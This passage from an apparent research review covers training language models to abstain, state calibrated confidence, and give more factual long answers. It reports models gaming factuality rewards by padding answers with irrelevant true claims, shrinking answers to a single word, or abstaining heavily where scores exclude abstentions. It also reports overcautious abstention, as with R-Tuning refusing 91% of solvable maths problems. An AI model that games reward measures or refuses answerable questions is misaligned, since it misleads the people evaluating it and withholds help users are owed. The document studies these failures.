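When the model answered from memory, the whole improvement came from abstaining. It got slightly fewer questions right than before, but 60% of the answers it gave were right, up from 38%. When it had documents to consult, it also answered more questions correctly, so only part of the fall in errors came from abstaining.

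Rewarding a model for abstaining can make it too cautious. When Wei and colleagues raised the reward for abstaining from 0 to 0.5, wrong answers on CRAG fell from 19.4% to 15.8%, but right answers also fell, from 56.6% to 50.5%. R-Tuning, an older method that trains a model to imitate "I don't know" on questions it always gets wrong, caused far more excess caution. On a set of school mathematics problems, the R-Tuning model abstained 91.3% of the time, although it had solved 83% of them before training, while the TruthRL model abstained 2.7% of the time.

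### Letting the user set the threshold

A fixed penalty suits only one level of risk. Someone brainstorming may want guesses, while someone checking a criminal record may not. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, tried to train a single model to follow the threshold given in each question, using a different random threshold for each training question. But the threshold had little effect on how often the model abstained, and the model tended to abstain too often even when wrong answers carried no penalty.

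The cause seems to be a step in GRPO, according to *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026). GRPO divides each reward's distance from the group average by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose half of a model's attempts at a question are wrong and the other half are abstentions. If the penalty for a wrong answer is 1, each reward is 0.5 from the average and the standard deviation is also 0.5. If the penalty is 9, both numbers are 4.5. The division gives −1 for wrong answers and +1 for abstentions in both cases, so the model receives the same training signal.

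Their method, RLEC, omits the division. It also scales down the rewards at high thresholds, more so as training goes on, because the largest penalties would otherwise dominate. They tested Qwen3 4B on eight benchmarks of mathematics, science and factual knowledge. As the requested accuracy rose from 10% to 90%, the model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and the accuracy of its answers rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% target.

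The model did much worse on a version of SimpleQA, whose obscure facts are the closest of the eight tests to the dates and places that models invent. Across ten accuracy targets, its answers fell short by an average of 38 percentage points, compared with 39 for a model trained only to be right. Its better overall score suggests that it answered fewer of these questions, but most of the answers it gave were wrong. As He and colleagues point out, errors on such questions more often come from missing knowledge, which leaves fewer questions that the model can identify as answerable.

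### Stating a confidence with each answer

A model can also answer every question and report how sure it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to do this with the reward

R = c − (s − c)²

Here c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and s is the model's stated confidence, from 0 to 1. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting error. A wrong answer stated with 90% confidence earns −0.81, and one stated with 10% confidence earns −0.01.

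If an answer's true chance of being right is p, the average reward is highest when the stated confidence s equals p, and that reward is p². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its confidence honestly. A logarithmic penalty can instead favor a deliberately wrong answer, because a wrong answer stated with 0% confidence would earn 0, while an answer with a 50% chance of being right, stated with 50% confidence, would average about −0.19.

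Damani and colleagues call the method RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). They trained Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. In two thirds of the examples, they removed one or both of the paragraphs the model needed.

| | Rewarded only for right answers | RLCR |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% |
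| Calibration error on HotpotQA | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Accuracy on six other datasets | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Calibration error on six other datasets | 0.46 | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, the model's confidence became very well calibrated, but about 38% of its answers were still false. The training made false answers easier to recognise but didn't make them less frequent. Kalai and colleagues show that calibration doesn't require accuracy, since a model that always answers wrongly and always states 0% confidence is perfectly calibrated. A program could hide answers below some confidence level, or readers could take the stated confidence into account themselves.

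A model's ability to judge its own answers may be partly separate from its knowledge of the facts. Wu and colleagues used a similar reward to train Qwen3 4B on mathematics alone, then tested it on SimpleQA. Its accuracy stayed at about 6%, but its confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones better, with AUROC rising from 0.56 to 0.70. Its calibration error fell from 0.82 to 0.46, which still left it badly overconfident.

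### Long answers: truer claims or fewer claims?

Most supporting detail appears in longer answers, where a model can reduce its errors by writing less. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) includes counts that help separate this effect from an improvement in accuracy.

The researchers had Llama models write several biographies of each person and scored each biography by the share of its claims that were likely to be true. One version checked the claims against Wikipedia. The other turned each claim into a question, had a model answer it 20 times, and used the share of answers that agreed. They then paired the biographies and trained the models to favour the higher-scoring one in each pair.

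The last column below estimates how many errors would have disappeared just because the output was shorter, by applying the original error rate to the new number of claims.

| | True claims per biography | False claims per biography | Fall in errors due to fewer claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1, before | 13.8 | 12.2 | – |
| Llama 1, Wikipedia | 14.8 | 3.8 | 41% |
| Llama 1, agreement | 10.6 | 2.9 | 63% |
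| Llama 2, before | 12.2 | 5.2 | – |
| Llama 2, Wikipedia | 17.1 | 2.0 | None |
| Llama 2, agreement | 11.3 | 2.1 | 38% |

Training on Wikipedia scores made the claims more accurate, and Llama 2 wrote more of them. Training on agreement relied more on leaving claims out, and both models made fewer true claims as a result. It also failed in one case, Llama 1 on medical questions, where the total number of claims increased and false ones rose from 6.3 to 6.9 per answer.

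Human fact-checkers confirmed the improvement for Llama 1 trained with Wikipedia scores, rating its biographies 85% accurate, up from 58%. Tian and colleagues also noticed simpler sentences and less storytelling, and some biographies listed accurate facts out of chronological order.

#### Rewarding accuracy and detail together

Later work scores answers as the model writes them during training, which gives the model more opportunity to exploit the score. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, found that rewarding accuracy alone produced much shorter answers, since one safe fact is easier to get right than fifty. Rewarding the number of true facts as well led to answers that strayed from the question. When someone asked who Leon Wildes was, a model replied that he was an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

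Their final reward has three parts:

R = F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μJ

F is the number of claims that web searches support, and T is the total number of claims. J is 1 if another model rates the answer above the original model's and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set how much the last two parts count.

Across six question sets, the trained model's claims were on average 23.1 percentage points more accurate, and its answers contained 23% more supported facts. If these averages can be combined, the total number of claims must have fallen, whatever the starting accuracy was. For example, a model that began with 50 true claims out of 100 would end with about 61 out of 84. Its false claims would fall from 50 to about 23, mainly because a larger share of its claims would be true.

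This reward can still favour adding a doubtful detail. Under the first part alone, adding a claim raises the average reward whenever its chance of being true is greater than F/(T + 1), which is roughly the accuracy of the answer so far. If 5 of 9 claims are true, F/(T + 1) is 0.5, so adding a date with a 60% chance of being right raises the average reward. The second part lowers this threshold further. A model that has written a mostly false biography therefore has less reason to leave out a guess than one that has written a mostly true biography, whereas a fixed penalty per claim would set the same threshold for both.

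An all-or-nothing reward avoids this problem. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) describes one that penalises an answer for any factual inconsistency, so each uncertain detail lowers the chance of earning the reward. But a model may do best under such a reward by saying very little. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that models often learned to avoid errors by giving overly brief or uninformative answers. Attempts to counter this revealed a trade-off between the number of claims and their accuracy, and the paper leaves the penalty to be set for each application.

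#### Do the gains hold up?

In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) rebuilt five factuality methods and could not fully reproduce the published results of any. They also trained Llama 3.1 8B with each method and tested the resulting models on the same short and long questions. With two exceptions on long answers, no method was significantly better than the original model.

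Some of the apparent gains came from changes that the measures don't count. KnowRL gives 2 points for a right answer, 1 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, so a model should answer only if it is more than two thirds sure. The model its developers released scored 5.7 on SimpleQA, compared with 2.0 for the model they started from. But it abstained on most of the questions, and the score excluded abstentions. Another method, FAITH, reduced long answers to a single word.

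The test of Chen and colleagues' method was less conclusive and shows little about what the full training would do, because Amatya and colleagues used only a tenth of the published training steps. Accuracy on biographies rose from 35.8% to 36.9%, and the number of supported claims fell from 12.1 to 10.9. The method's reward is a greater concern, because 36% of the biographies contained supported claims that had nothing to do with the question, as in the answer about Leon Wildes. Excluding irrelevant claims lowered accuracy by 4 to 15 percentage points for all the methods that wrote long answers.

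Measured accuracy also depended on the source of evidence and on the model acting as judge. Each changed the results more than any training method did, so a small gain on one fact-checking system may not appear on another.

### Does the confidence belong to the answer or to each detail?

A single confidence figure for a biography cannot show that the birthplace is reliable but the year is a guess. Wu and colleagues tried to train a model to give a separate figure for each step of a mathematical solution, although only the final answers had been graded. They combined the step figures into one figure for the whole solution and rewarded the model when the combined figure matched the grade.

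The method of combining the confidence figures for each step made a difference. One version multiplied them. If a wrong solution has ten steps, each stated with 80% confidence, this gives an overall confidence of about 11%. That is reasonable for the whole solution, but every step still looks fairly safe. The other version used the lowest figure, which encourages the model to identify the weakest step.

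On a set of very hard problems, the AUROC for telling right steps from wrong ones rose from 0.62 before training to 0.74 with multiplication and 0.79 with the lowest figure. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.72 without this training. Its calibration error was lower than the trained models', but mainly because 89% of its steps were right; its confidence hardly varied with whether a step was correct.

This approach may not carry over to invented details. In mathematics, a wrong step usually makes the final answer wrong, so the final answer provides indirect evidence about the steps. A biography has no such final answer, and a false year of birth leaves most of the other claims true, so someone has to check the year itself to train a model on it.

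In *LoVeC*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) came closer to rating each supporting detail. They used reinforcement learning to train models to add a confidence figure to each statement as they write a long answer. On three datasets, these figures were better calibrated than those from methods that compare a model's repeated answers, and producing them was about 20 times faster. But one statement can contain several claims. If a model gives 60% confidence to "the state auditor fined Verrel in 2016", the reader can't tell whether the fine, the auditor or the year is in doubt. The detail also stays in the text, so a further step must remove it or make it vaguer, as selective abstraction does using its own confidence ratings.

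### What is known about deployed models

GPT-5-mini often abstained on SimpleQA, which is consistent with training that discourages guessing. But when instructed to guess, it was wrong about as often as the older o4-mini, so it had been withholding doubtful answers rather than getting more of them right. The two models differ in many ways, so the comparison cannot show which part of the training was responsible.

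Some developers now distinguish errors from abstentions in their documents. Kalai and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, which uses a "net score" that adds a point for a right answer and subtracts one for a wrong answer. They also cite OpenAI's published guidelines, which rank a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but don't specify how much worse an error is.

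Kalai and colleagues think hallucination rates are substantially lower than in early models. But Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 had negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9, which shows that they still answered too readily, even when told the marking rule. SimpleQA asks for one fact at a time, so these results don't measure how often the same models add a false date or official to a longer answer.
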